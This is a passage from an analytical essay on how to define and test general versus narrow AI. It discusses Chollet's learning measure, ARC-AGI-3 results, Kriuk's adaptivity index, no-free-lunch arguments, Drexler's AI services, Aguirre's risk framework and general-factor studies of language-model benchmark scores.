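The test still ranks GPT-5 above GPT-4 under any weights, because GPT-5 beats or equals GPT-4 on all ten abilities. A system's exact distance from 100% depends much more on the choices made in designing the test, and "substantially short of strong AI" refers to that distance.

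### Skill per unit of experience

In breadth tests, learning is one ability among many. Morris and colleagues require it of general systems, and the ten-part score includes memory storage, which is largely the ability to acquire new information. The roboticist Murray Shanahan gives learning a bigger role. Morris and colleagues quote his definition of AGI as AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". A system that can do hardly anything now could meet that standard if it could learn those tasks.

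François Chollet, an AI researcher, goes further in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how different the new situations were from the ones it practised on. His full measure is long. With the required level of skill held fixed and the order of training left out, it comes to:

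I = average over tasks of [ w × GD / (P + E) ]

- I is the system's intelligence over a chosen range of tasks.
- w is the weight, or importance, of a task.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, meaning how much of the solution the system could not have got just by doing well in practice. It is 0 if practice covers everything in the test and 1 if practice is no help.
- P is prior knowledge, the share of the solution that the system had before it began.
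- E is experience, the amount of relevant information that the system received while learning.

Suppose two systems reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game. The game has a generalisation difficulty of 0.8 and a weight of 1, and both systems start with prior knowledge of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.3, so its score on Chollet's measure is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. The second needs 1.9 and scores 0.8 / 2 = 0.4. The measure therefore rates the first system as five times as intelligent as the second.

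This is why Chollet gives little credit for skill that a developer has bought. With enough money, a company can collect so many examples that the test contains nothing new to the system, and then GD and the score both fall towards zero. If the test still contains something new, the extra training increases E, which also lowers the score. AlphaGo learned from professionals' games and from playing against itself, and its skill at Go is mostly evidence of how much Go it had seen. A person who reaches a decent standard after fifty games has shown more of what Chollet means by intelligence, even though AlphaGo would beat her every time.

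Developers can also give a system skill by writing the answer into the program, and the formula handles this less well. If the whole solution to the card game is there from the start, P is 1 and E is 0, so the system scores 0.8, twice as much as the slow learner. A fair test therefore needs tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the system, because developers can't write in the solution to a game they have never heard of.

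The exact measure is also impossible to calculate, because Chollet defines GD, P and E through the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and no general method can find that length. A learning test therefore has to approximate the formula by using puzzles that need little prior knowledge and allowing little practice on each.

Dhar and colleagues argue that such tests emphasize the wrong thing. They find that higher scores on Chollet's puzzles do not reliably predict which models users prefer or which do best on practical tasks, and they see no need to assume a hidden quality called intelligence behind a wide range of skills. This is a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its puzzle score, but it is a weaker objection to the learning test, because Chollet was not trying to measure usefulness. A system trained in a thousand skills may be more useful today than a fast learner with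 ten. But breadth on today's tasks does not guarantee success on a task that appears next year, and the learning test would show a difference there.

### ARC-AGI-3 and training for the test

The current version of Chollet's test is ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize Foundation. It places a system in small, game-like environments without instructions, and the system must learn the rules and what counts as winning by trial. People can solve all of the environments. When the test came out in March 2026, the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported a top score of 0.37% among leading AI models, and a revision in April raised this to 0.50%. In July, in *Claude Opus 5*, the foundation reported 30.16% for Anthropic's model of that name. In September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reported two results for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

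The two September results come from the same model on the same day, and they differ because of the harness, the software that passes the task to the model, keeps track of what has happened and carries out the model's moves. The foundation got 62.7% with its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and it uses that figure for comparisons. It got 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. OpenAI says Astra has saturated the test, but the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

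Which figure better reflects the system's ability to learn depends on what counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues would test the model together with its built-in tools, which favours the higher figure if customers get the same features. Under Chollet's formula, what the features contain also matters. A general method for keeping useful notes is part of a good learner, much like a good memory, but a method suited to these particular games would be prior knowledge and should count against the score.

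The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months raises the objection that developers can train for a learning test like any other. Keeping the test environments secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but it doesn't stop a company from building thousands of similar games and training on those. The model would then start the test with long practice at exploring small worlds without instructions. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about the same kind of training for breadth tests and recommend rewording questions or using similar but distinct ones. These changes are better at detecting memorised answers than practice at a type of puzzle.

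Chollet's formula accounts for this, because practice on similar games lowers GD and increases P or E, but the published score leaves out the training that produced the result. Two models that score 62.7% could therefore differ enormously in intelligence as he defines it. So far, test designers have responded by writing a new kind of test when models master the old one. If a model did well on each new kind as soon as it appeared, it would be hard to attribute its scores to training for the test. The leading models of March 2026 did very badly when they first encountered ARC-AGI-3. Later models did much better once the format was public, but the scores alone don't show whether they improved at learning or were trained for the format.

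### Who does the adapting

Kriuk (2026) calls a system narrow if a human has to change it from outside whenever new circumstances require it to behave differently, however many tasks it can do. He counts writing a new prompt, retraining a model and choosing which documents it can search as such changes, and concludes that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, are mostly narrow. His *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* is an independent monograph from May 2026 and reports no experiments.

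This use of "narrow" is unusual, since a system could do hundreds of tasks and still count as narrow. His category is closer to the working definition of weak AI, because in both a person does something the system can't do for itself. The owner of the phone with three apps, for example, adapts it to the Polish letter by deciding which app to open next.

To measure progress, he offers an adaptivity index:

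α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the average number of settings that people must choose for each new task, h_max is the number that a hand-tuned specialist system needs, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. If a specialist needs 50 settings and a more adaptive system needs 5 while performing 90% as well, the index is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Kriuk admits that the index is crude and that developers could game it by having people choose settings during training, when the index doesn't count them. The index also depends on the range of tasks. A chess engine needs no new settings from one game of chess to the next, so over that range its index could be 1. Somebody still has to decide how wide the range should be, which is also the problem with the breadth test.

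Defining what counts as adapting is harder. If giving a chatbot a new prompt means that a human has adapted it, then a manager who gives an employee a new assignment has adapted the employee, and most working people are narrow. Kriuk himself accepts learning from examples in the prompt as a way for a system to reconfigure itself. Suppose a user shows a chatbot three invoices that she has sorted correctly, and it sorts the next hundred. She supplied the examples and the chatbot worked out the rule, so the definition needs to specify which of these determines whether a human adapted the system or it adapted itself.

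Kriuk's wording is also too generous to simple systems. Read literally, it makes a system narrow only if humans produce every change in its behaviour. A thermostat turns on the heating by itself when the evening gets cold, so it would not count as narrow unless the cold is treated as an ordinary input rather than a change in circumstances. Kriuk does say that narrowness comes in degrees, and the idea works better that way. It is sensible to ask how much human work it takes to keep a system useful as conditions change, and neither a breadth score nor a puzzle score measures this.

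### Three systems under each test

A chess engine, the protein program AlphaFold and a leading AI agent of 2026 show where the tests disagree. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. The agent is a general-purpose model, such as GPT-6 Astra, with tools and a harness. Most of the verdicts below are inferred from the published criteria, since none of these authors rated all three systems.

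| Test | Chess engine | AlphaFold | Leading agent of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Superhuman, narrow | Superhuman, narrow | General, with a level that depends on the task list |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | G.1 | G.1 | At least G.3 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Near 0% | Near 0% | No published score |
| Chollet | Learns no new kinds of task | Learns no new kinds of task | Strong on ARC-AGI-3, after an unknown amount of practice |
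| Kriuk | Narrow | Narrow | Mostly narrow |

By every test, the chess engine and AlphaFold are far from strong AI, though for different reasons. Both have a very narrow range. Predicting protein shapes is not among the abilities of a well-educated adult, so it adds nothing to AlphaFold's ten-part score. AlphaFold does generalise to proteins that were not in its training data, but only within this one task. If a chemist wanted it to plan an experiment, someone would have to build a different system.

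The verdict on the chess engine is less certain if the system under test is the program that trained the player rather than the finished player. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method to master chess, shogi and Go, starting with little prior knowledge beyond the rules of each game. Mastering all three this way would lift it from G.1 to G.2. But it played millions of games against itself, so its experience term is huge and it is still an inefficient learner in Chollet's sense.

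How the agent is classified depends on the test. On the grid it belongs in the general column, and it is at least as broad as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put at G.3. Whether it has reached G.4 or Competent AGI depends on what counts as a majority of human tasks. Its ARC-AGI-3 results suggest it is much closer to strong AI than any earlier system, unless training for the format explains them. By Kriuk's test it is still mostly narrow as long as engineers write its harness and retrain it when conditions change.

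The sharpest disagreement is over an agent that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game within a session but loses everything it learned when the session ends. It could get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and a zero for long-term memory storage. If it saved its notes to a file and read them the next day, DeepMind's researchers would say it has a memory, while Hendrycks's group would call the file a workaround.

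## The view that no single line is worth drawing

An agent that learns an unfamiliar game and then forgets it is close to strong AI on one test and far from it on another. Some people respond by looking for a better test, while others think we shouldn't try to draw a single line between narrow and general AI. Some in the second group think that nothing is fully general, including humans. Others think that a collection of specialised programs could do whatever a general system could, or that a single scale mixes up properties that should have separate names.

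### The "no free lunch" theorem

The claim that nothing is fully general rests largely on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems.

Suppose a bus has been late on ten Mondays in a row, and two programs have to predict the next three. One always predicts that the pattern will continue, and the other always predicts that it will break. Three Mondays can go eight ways. If all eight are equally likely after the ten late ones, the past record doesn't help either program, and each gets 1.5 predictions right on average, the same as someone tossing a coin.

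A program can outperform other programs only if some continuations are more likely than others and it favours the likely ones. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) concludes that nobody can separate how well a system learns from the assumptions built into it, and that any such assumptions suit some problems better than others.

An even draw from all possible problems, however, would look nothing like the problems found in the world. For example, twenty yes-or-no features can combine in 1,048,576 ways. A rule for sorting objects by those features can answer yes or no for each combination, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules. Fewer than 2^1,001 of them can be described in 1,000 binary digits or less. Nearly every rule in an even draw is therefore a table of about a million unconnected answers. Few people would want to predict the entries in such a table, and no method could work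 out one from the others.

A learner in the real world can assume that patterns tend to continue and that similar cases tend to have similar answers. Those assumptions help with bus times, Polish grammar and chess positions. So the theorem rules out a system that learns equally well whatever the world is like, but not one that can learn as wide a range of things as a person can.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

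In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use the theorem to argue that AI researchers should give up generality as a goal. They also argue that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on fewer tasks will do better at them.

This assumes that every task needs its own share. A child who learns to read has not divided her effort among all the books she can now read. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but point out that it can do harm when they compete for the same parts of a network. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks. Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry, but they allow an exception for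 a system that develops specialised parts internally and sends each task to the right one. This is a large concession, because a general system need not use the same parts for everything.

They also deny that people are general. Evolution made us good at what survival required, which is why walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, although chess is much easier than walking for computers. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other people, and is bad at it by the standard of ordinary chess software.

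Goldfeder and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objected to this argument in December 2025 and that Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis said that their co-author Yann LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. He argued that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

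The reply is correct, but it barely weakens the idea of strong AI. Strong AI needs the range of a human mind, which can cover a tiny fraction of all possible problems and still be vastly wider than a chess program's. The Carlsen example has a similar weakness, because it concerns how well people play chess and not how many things they can learn. Millions of people have learned chess even though humans didn't evolve to play it.

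In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to outperform humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they can't do. They measure it by how fast the system acquires new skills. They consider Chollet's definition the closest to theirs, but reject both his word "general" and his view that human intelligence should be the benchmark.

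They want a definition to be feasible, consistent and measurable, and they criticize existing definitions on these grounds. Excellence at every computable task is not feasible. Definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent because they call a limited range "general". A definition based on most economically valuable work is impossible to assess because the list of work keeps growing.

The paper's own proposal does not fully meet the last requirement. Suppose one system learns a new board game in an hour and a new language in a month, while another takes a month to learn the game and an hour to learn the language. Which one adapts faster depends on how much each task counts, so the problem of choosing and weighting tasks returns. The paper also leaves "useful" undefined, suggesting that it could mean economic value or whatever society agrees on. The phrase "any task humans can do" still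 makes humans part of the standard. The proposal amounts to a new and very demanding line based on capacity to learn, and the phone with its three apps clearly falls short of it.

### General at which tasks?

If every learner suits some problems better than others, anyone who calls a system general ought to specify the problems. Majumdar builds this into the notation:

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

Here A is the system, T is a family of tasks, μ is the mix of tasks (how often each one comes up), Π is the measure of performance, and B is the budget of computing power, memory, time and other resources. "A is AGI" is an incomplete statement until someone fills in the other four. The system's average performance is

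G = E[ Π(τ, A; B) ]

where τ is a task picked at random from the mix and E is the average over such picks. Suppose a system scores 0.9 at translating letters and 0.2 at diagnosing faulty boilers. If nine tasks in ten are letters, its average is 0.83. If nine in ten are boilers, its average is 0.27, although the system is the same.

This is a good reason to name the tasks when calling a system general, but a weaker reason to think that the word describes nothing. Majumdar proves that the verdict depends on the mix of tasks by comparing a mix containing only a task that the system does well with one containing only a task that it does badly. Neither mix tests breadth, and two mixes that each contain many kinds of task may well give the same verdict. Some rankings also hold for any mix, as GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 did under any weighting of the ten human abilities.

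Majumdar also argues that generality is fragile because "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can destroy it. The theorem behind this claim is weaker. Suppose the definition lets a system fail at up to 5% of tasks. A system that fails at none would lose its status only if tasks it can't do came to make up more than 5% of the mix. One that already fails at 4% could lose it if just over 1% of the mix were replaced. So the fragility depends on how far the system's failure rate is below the limit, which evaluators can estimate for any mix they can sample.

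Majumdar's conditions for AGI keep much of the old distinction between narrow and general, including the line at combining skills, but apply it to a described set of tasks. Under one condition, practice on some tasks must improve average performance on new ones, which excludes what the paper calls a "bag of independent skills". Under another, a system that can do two tasks separately must nearly always be able to combine them without an explosive increase in resources. On a mix of letters, routes and chess problems, the phone fails both conditions, because translating more letters does not improve its chess and it cannot pass an address to the route planner.

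The paper goes on to call forecasts of when AGI will arrive a category error. That criticism is fair for forecasters who name no tasks, but those who specify a test and a pass mark have mostly avoided the error.

### General ability without a general agent

Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building the best possible specialists and engineering coordination between them where necessary. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) had already worked out in detail how far this approach could go. He starts with the AI services that companies sell, such as translation, image recognition and search. Under what he calls "comprehensive AI services", the range grows until it covers practically any task, including developing new services. People supply the goals, and no single agent runs all the services.

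Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service is a tile that covers part of the space, and broader services are larger tiles. A program turns each request and service into a list of numbers, then sends the request to the service with the most similar list. If the request falls in a gap between tiles, a service that trains other services makes a new specialist, which takes more time and resources the first time. Broader, slower services support this one with AI research, searching for new designs and training methods. If the phone's owner needed a boat to reach an island, and no app dealt with boats, this arrangement would produce an app that did.

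As evidence that matching requests to specialist services could work, Drexler cites an algorithm that the online retailer Alibaba uses to recommend products. It finds the 100 closest matches among more than ten million items in milliseconds. This shows that looking up a service can be fast, but not that requests divide neatly into jobs for specialists. For example, "What should I do about this letter?" doesn't obviously belong to any one specialist.

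Drexler answers that some services would coordinate others. He points out that large organisations already do things that no individual could, by dividing the work among people who know different things. The manager of a chemical plant has to coordinate chemists, engineers and accountants, but needs only a little of what each knows. He also describes a translation network in which one part passes sentence fragments to a few of thousands of small "expert" networks. The experts all started with the same design but specialised during training.

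The translation network is awkward evidence for his argument because its engineers trained it as one system, so it could equally well illustrate how a single general system might organise itself. In practice, it may be hard to tell a collection of specialists from one system with specialised parts.

Each of Drexler's services is weak AI by itself, since it does only one kind of task, such as translating or planning routes. Yet together the services could eventually do everything that strong AI could do. Drexler concludes that "broad, extensible, integrated CAIS in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence", where CAIS is his abbreviation for comprehensive AI services. This is a problem for a definition that looks for integration inside a single system, because someone who checked the programs one at a time would call every one of them weak and miss what they could do together.

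The sensible fix is to apply the definition to whatever works together without a person in between, as with the phone and its router. Under Drexler's plan, the collection would combine its skills and choose among them, while people would still choose the goals. Whether the collection counted as strong AI would depend on whether a strong system must choose its own goals, which the working definition leaves unclear.

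A defender of a single line could insist that strong AI must be one agent with its own goals and memory. "Strong" would then describe how a system is organised. That organisation may matter for safety, as may interactions among many systems, but we can infer little from it about what the whole system can do.

Drexler also points out that a narrow task can require broad knowledge. A first-rate translator of technical and literary texts would benefit from knowing chemistry, history and psychology, but it would still only translate.

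### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Drexler's services would have great breadth but little independence. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes that separation explicit by describing AI systems in terms of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and the ability to adapt) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre thinks AGI's greatest dangers come from combining high levels of all three, a combination he considered unique to humans in March 2025.

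| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | High | Low | High at driving |
| Trustworthy but limited personal assistant | High | High | Low |
| Very capable system that only answers questions | Low | High | High |
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High at predicting protein shapes |
| Skilled person | High | High | High |

These are Aguirre's own examples, though AlphaFold's ratings for autonomy and intelligence follow from his definitions and not from anything he says about it.

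The working definition of weak AI treats some of these properties as one. Combining skills depends mainly on generality and intelligence, while choosing the next step or goal without help depends heavily on autonomy. A question-answering system that uses all its stored knowledge but never acts could count as weak, and so could a self-driving car that needs no help but can only drive. Someone told only that both systems were weak would not know which limitation to rely on in each.

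Even Aguirre uses "weak" in two ways. His table of terms gives "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI, but when he discusses the law, he calls a general and autonomous assistant "weak" because its competence is limited. Saying whether a system is narrow or has limited competence removes the confusion.

It also lets lawmakers write different rules for different combinations of properties. For systems that are high on all three, Aguirre proposes strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if nobody can prove they were at fault. Developers could qualify for ordinary fault-based liability by showing that their system lacked one of the properties, and more easily if it lacked two. A self-driving car would stay under existing rules.

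The three properties are not independent, though. Aguirre notes that an increase in one capability usually comes with increases in others, and that developers can turn language models into agents by putting extra software around them. A company could sell a highly capable system as passive, and a customer could make it autonomous soon after. An exemption for passive systems therefore needs some assurance that they will stay passive.

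### What a vague boundary is good for

Defenders of the line between narrow and general AI can accept much of this and still keep it. The line between a village and a city is also vague, but many places clearly fall on one side or the other. A chess engine is clearly narrow by any of the tests, and a system that could do every job a person can do, choosing its own methods, would clearly not be. Aguirre similarly describes his categories of AI as points on continuous spectra, but keeps them because they mark important thresholds in AI's effects on society.

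This is a good answer to the objection that ability comes in degrees, but it doesn't answer the objection that there are several kinds of ability. The self-driving car and the passive question-answerer are each far past the line on one property and far short of it on another. Moving the line or drawing it more exactly would not help to classify them, as it might for a settlement that could be a large village or a small town.

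The distinction remains most useful for predicting what a system might do. Calling a system narrow is informative when it means people know in advance what kinds of things it will do. Aguirre observes that a top chess program makes moves no human could predict, but it won't do anything except play chess. Its developers can list the situations it will meet and test it in them. But GPT-4's developers trained it to predict text, and it acquired abilities they had neither intended nor foreseen.

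Comparisons of breadth also make sense if they specify the tasks and resources, such as the claim that one system handles more kinds of office work than another on the same budget. Saying only that a system has become general is much less meaningful.

Legal rules need more precision than either use provides, because a company has to know whether a rule applies to it. Aguirre therefore bases his hard limits on the amount of computation, which can be counted. He would initially cap the total that goes into any AI output at 10^27 arithmetic operations, and the rate at 10^20 a second. He admits that this is a crude substitute, since computation is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

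Narrowness can still reduce a developer's legal duties under Aguirre's scheme, but it does not always. He thinks an expert virology system should probably face stricter scrutiny than its general capability would call for, even if it is narrow and takes no action of its own.

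## Whether skill in one domain shows general reasoning

Skill at something hard is fairly good evidence of general ability in people but much weaker evidence in machines. This is because a machine may reach the same score by a method that requires no general ability, and chess is the standard example.

### How computers mastered chess

In *The Chess Player who Couldn't Pass the Salt*, the software engineer George Neville-Neil, writing as Kode Vicious, writes that early AI researchers had no clear account of how people think, so they looked for substitutes they could measure, starting with game playing. Chess suited them because its rules are easy to code, yet it has enough possible moves to make winning difficult. He adds that people assumed brilliant chess players were brilliant in general.

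There was a reasonable argument for expecting a machine that played chess well to have general reasoning ability. A human player remembers similar positions, makes plans, guesses what the opponent wants and decides which of several dozen moves deserve attention. These abilities are all useful outside chess. If playing well required them, a machine that played well would have them too.

Chess programs turned out to need only search and evaluation. An evaluation function scores each position. A simple one counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, then subtracts the opponent's total. Better ones add terms for factors such as king safety. The search lists the program's legal moves, the opponent's replies, the program's answers to those, and so on to some depth. The program scores the last positions it reaches and works backwards, assuming each side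 picks its best move. If one move wins a pawn but lets the opponent take a queen, for a total of −8, and another changes nothing, for a total of 0, the program picks the second.

With 30 legal moves in each chess position, looking six moves ahead (three by each side) produces 729 million final positions. But once a program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it can ignore the other replies to that move. If it happens to examine the best moves first, this shortcut leaves about 54,000 final positions and gives the same answer. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second. It won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and a match against him in 1997.

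Modern chess engines learn their evaluation functions from millions of positions instead of relying on programmers to write them, and an engine running on a phone can beat a grandmaster. But the function still only turns a chess position into a number, so it can't be used to read a letter in Polish.

### From human scores to machine scores

Kode Vicious asks whether someone who could beat a grandmaster but could not pass the salt when asked would be intelligent. He concludes that neither chess nor any other single skill shows intelligence. This goes too far as a claim about people, because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed this pattern in 1904 and explained it by a general factor, g. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports that g typically accounts for 40–60% of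 the variation in people's scores across a set of tests. Different sets of tests give nearly the same g, and it strongly predicts results at school and work.

If a stranger solves hard algebra problems, we can reasonably expect her to pick up accounting faster than average. This inference relies on how abilities are related in people rather than on anything about algebra. Suppose that 20% of people in the top tenth for general ability could reach a certain standard at chess within a year, and 2% of everyone else could. Someone who reaches it then has about a 53% chance of being in the top tenth, up from 10%. Practically every chess engine reaches the same standard, and none of them has general ability, so an engine's reaching it is no evidence of general ability.

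Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, explains that showing a test measures a trait requires ruling out other causes of differences in scores. If one person scores lower than another on a science test, for example, the test's designers have to rule out causes such as mathematical ability or luck. Designers of AI benchmarks mostly try to cover a subject with an enormous number of questions instead. MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, has 15,908. This works less well for traits like reasoning, because they appear in an unlimited number of situations and nobody can prove that a set of questions covers them all. Psychologists' checks on human tests don't show that the tests measure the same traits in AI, because those checks concern the causes of people's answers.

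Some evidence suggests that people and language models find different things hard. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, adapted three psychological tests for ten models. In one test, the participant opens boxes to find hidden tokens, and each token moves to a new box once found. Eleven people did well, and did better when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so the hard part for them was remembering. The models always had the full record, yet several scored near zero on the harder version when they had to read the boxes from an image. Adding a text description raised GPT-5's score from 0.631 to 0.989, although the text contained no new information.

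Across the tests, the conditions that people found hard were not generally harder for eight of the ten models, and for some of these models they tended to be easier. The other two, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with people about which conditions were hard about as closely as people agreed with one another. These were the two best models in the study, so the mismatch may be shrinking as models improve, though the comparison group was only eleven people.

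A single skill can still be evidence of general reasoning, depending on whether a narrow method can produce it. Such a method exists for chess, but nobody has found one for answering whatever a stranger chooses to ask. A system that answers such questions well must at least have a wide range of knowledge.

### A general factor in language models

A chess engine has only one skill, so it can't show whether skills correlate in systems that have many. Language models have many skills, and their scores on different tests correlate even more strongly than people's do. This is the best evidence that success in one domain helps predict success in others.

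To measure it, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then work out the correlation between every pair of tests. They look for the single weighted total that captures as much of the variation as possible. Its share is

share = λ₁ / K

where K is the number of tests and λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations, is the variance of that total when every test has a variance of 1. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, and r isn't negative, λ₁ is 1 + (K − 1)r. Ten tests that all correlate at 0.7 give 7.3/10, or 73%, while ten unrelated tests give 10%. This method is principal component analysis. Factor analysis is similar but first sets aside the variation that is peculiar to each test.

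Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for a general factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor. They thought it reflected achievement, like the knowledge people acquire at school, more than intelligence.

Work from 2026 on newer models gives higher figures. In a factor analysis of 156 models, Haznitrama and colleagues found that one factor explained 75% of the variation, with all ten benchmarks closely tied to it. Krakauer used five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) covers 96 model configurations, each of which is one model at one reasoning setting. It includes four economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional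 work or tasks that need several steps with tools.

| Study | Sample | Tests | Method | Share of the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 models | 12 | Factor analysis | About 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues (March 2026) | 156 models | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Krakauer (April 2026) | 19 models | 5 | Principal components | 90% |
| Zhu (August 2026) | 96 configurations | 12 | Principal components | 79.4% |

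The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Zhu and Haznitrama's team both took their scores from the same public leaderboard, run by Artificial Analysis. The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Zhu cites one earlier study that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60 models.

In a separate analysis that doesn't depend on counting factors, Zhu hid the scores for each economic benchmark in turn and predicted them from the average of the other eleven tests. The predictions accounted for 77% of the variation between configurations, though the eleven tests included the other economic benchmarks, which made the job easier. For this group of systems, a model's performance on most tests is a good guide to its performance on another.

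### Why the factor's share fell

Krakauer also looked at models released close together. The first component explained 92% of the variation on the five benchmarks among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77% among seven from April to September 2024. He attributes the drop to companies beginning to specialise after a period in which they had all taken the same approach, training larger models on more data, which improved their models at everything together. Some companies then tuned models for code or gave them tools, and some used designs in which different parts of a network handle different inputs.

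That may be right, but seven models per period is very few. Krakauer shows that each figure is higher than chance would produce, but doesn't show that the difference between them is larger than chance would produce. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach full marks, the gaps between them shrink and small quirks of each test matter more, which can weaken correlations even without any specialisation.

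His paper gives a still lower figure of 64% for models from September 2024 onwards, but this is based on only four models and four benchmarks. When he randomly shuffled the scores of seven models to remove any real connection between the tests, the first component still exceeded 64% about one time in twenty. He acknowledges that the second factor he sees emerging in this period is therefore unconfirmed.

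Krakauer also finds that, after subtracting the general component, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, and he takes this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. Much of the negative correlation follows from the arithmetic. If five tests count about equally towards a total, the remainders of a model's five scores after removing that total must add up to about zero, so a high remainder on one test requires low ones elsewhere. The average correlation between the remainders would be about −0.25 for any set of models, and Krakauer reports −0.24.

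Release dates also push up all the correlations, because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the first component's share for all 19 models dropped from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar correction, and the main factor's share of the variation the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the margin of error included no fall at all. A large common factor remained in both cases.

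### Correlation without a common ability

A general factor summarises how scores vary together. It may or may not correspond to a general ability inside each system that causes the scores. Psychologists have argued since Spearman over whether g reflects such an ability, and Krakauer points out that the same question arises for language models. Their scores might vary together because the models share a way of reasoning, or because they learned from much the same text.

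Imagine a hundred brands of phone, each with a translation app and a chess app that share no code. Some makers have more money than others and spend it on both apps. Let C be the contribution of money to each app's score, and let E₁ and E₂ be everything else that affects the translation and chess scores:

- translation score = C + E₁
- chess score = C + E₂

Suppose C has a variance of 3, E₁ and E₂ each have a variance of 1, and the three are independent. Each score then has a variance of 4. Because the scores share only C, their covariance is 3 and their correlation is 0.75. The first component of the two tests would account for 87.5% of the variation. Yet if an engineer improves one phone's translation app, its E₁ goes up and its chess score does not change. Every phone is weak AI, and none has a general ability for the factor to measure.

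Language models may differ from the two separate apps in the example, because a single network does all of a model's work. This makes a shared way of reasoning more plausible for a model than for the apps. But the correlation alone can't show whether a model's skills rely on shared reasoning or are separate.

The choice of systems also affects the result. The 2026 studies cover only language models and leave out chess engines, AlphaFold and other specialised systems. Suppose two test scores correlate at 0.75 among 90 language models, and a researcher adds ten specialists that score three standard deviations above the language models' average on the first test and three below it on the second. The correlation across all 100 systems falls to about −0.08. This would not disprove the factor among language models, but the claim that skill in one domain goes with skill in others holds for those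 models and not for AI in general.

A factor also does not capture what all the systems in a sample have in common. If every model failed every question on a journey-planning test, the scores would not vary and the test could not affect the factor. The factor helps to predict which of two models will do better on a new test, but not whether either will do well.

### Whether learning one skill improves another

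The phone example depends on transfer, which is improvement on one task caused by learning another. Measuring it requires an experiment. A researcher could take two copies of a model, give one extra training in mathematics and the other the same amount on ordinary text, then test both on questions about law. The second copy is necessary because almost any extra training might help a little. The law questions should also look unlike the mathematics exercises. Otherwise, the first copy may score higher only because it has become better at, say, multiple-choice tests.

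The factor studies can't replace such an experiment, because they compare finished models that differ in many ways. The unplanned abilities of language models, such as writing code and passing exams, are also weak evidence of general reasoning. The models' training text contained a great deal of code and many exam answers, so they may have been trained on each skill directly.

Changing one thing about a single model is a more direct test. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, asked models for as many different ideas as possible in reply to scientific questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature. They counted ideas until a model repeated itself or stopped making sense. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged around 18 ideas per question when it answered directly and 31 to 35 when it could reason at length first. But Haznitrama and colleagues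 found that four models did better on multiple-choice pattern puzzles in text form with extended reasoning switched off. Reasoning at length is more general than searching chess moves, since a model can try it on almost any problem, but it doesn't always improve the results. These comparisons also varied only how models worked on a problem and left what they had learned unchanged.

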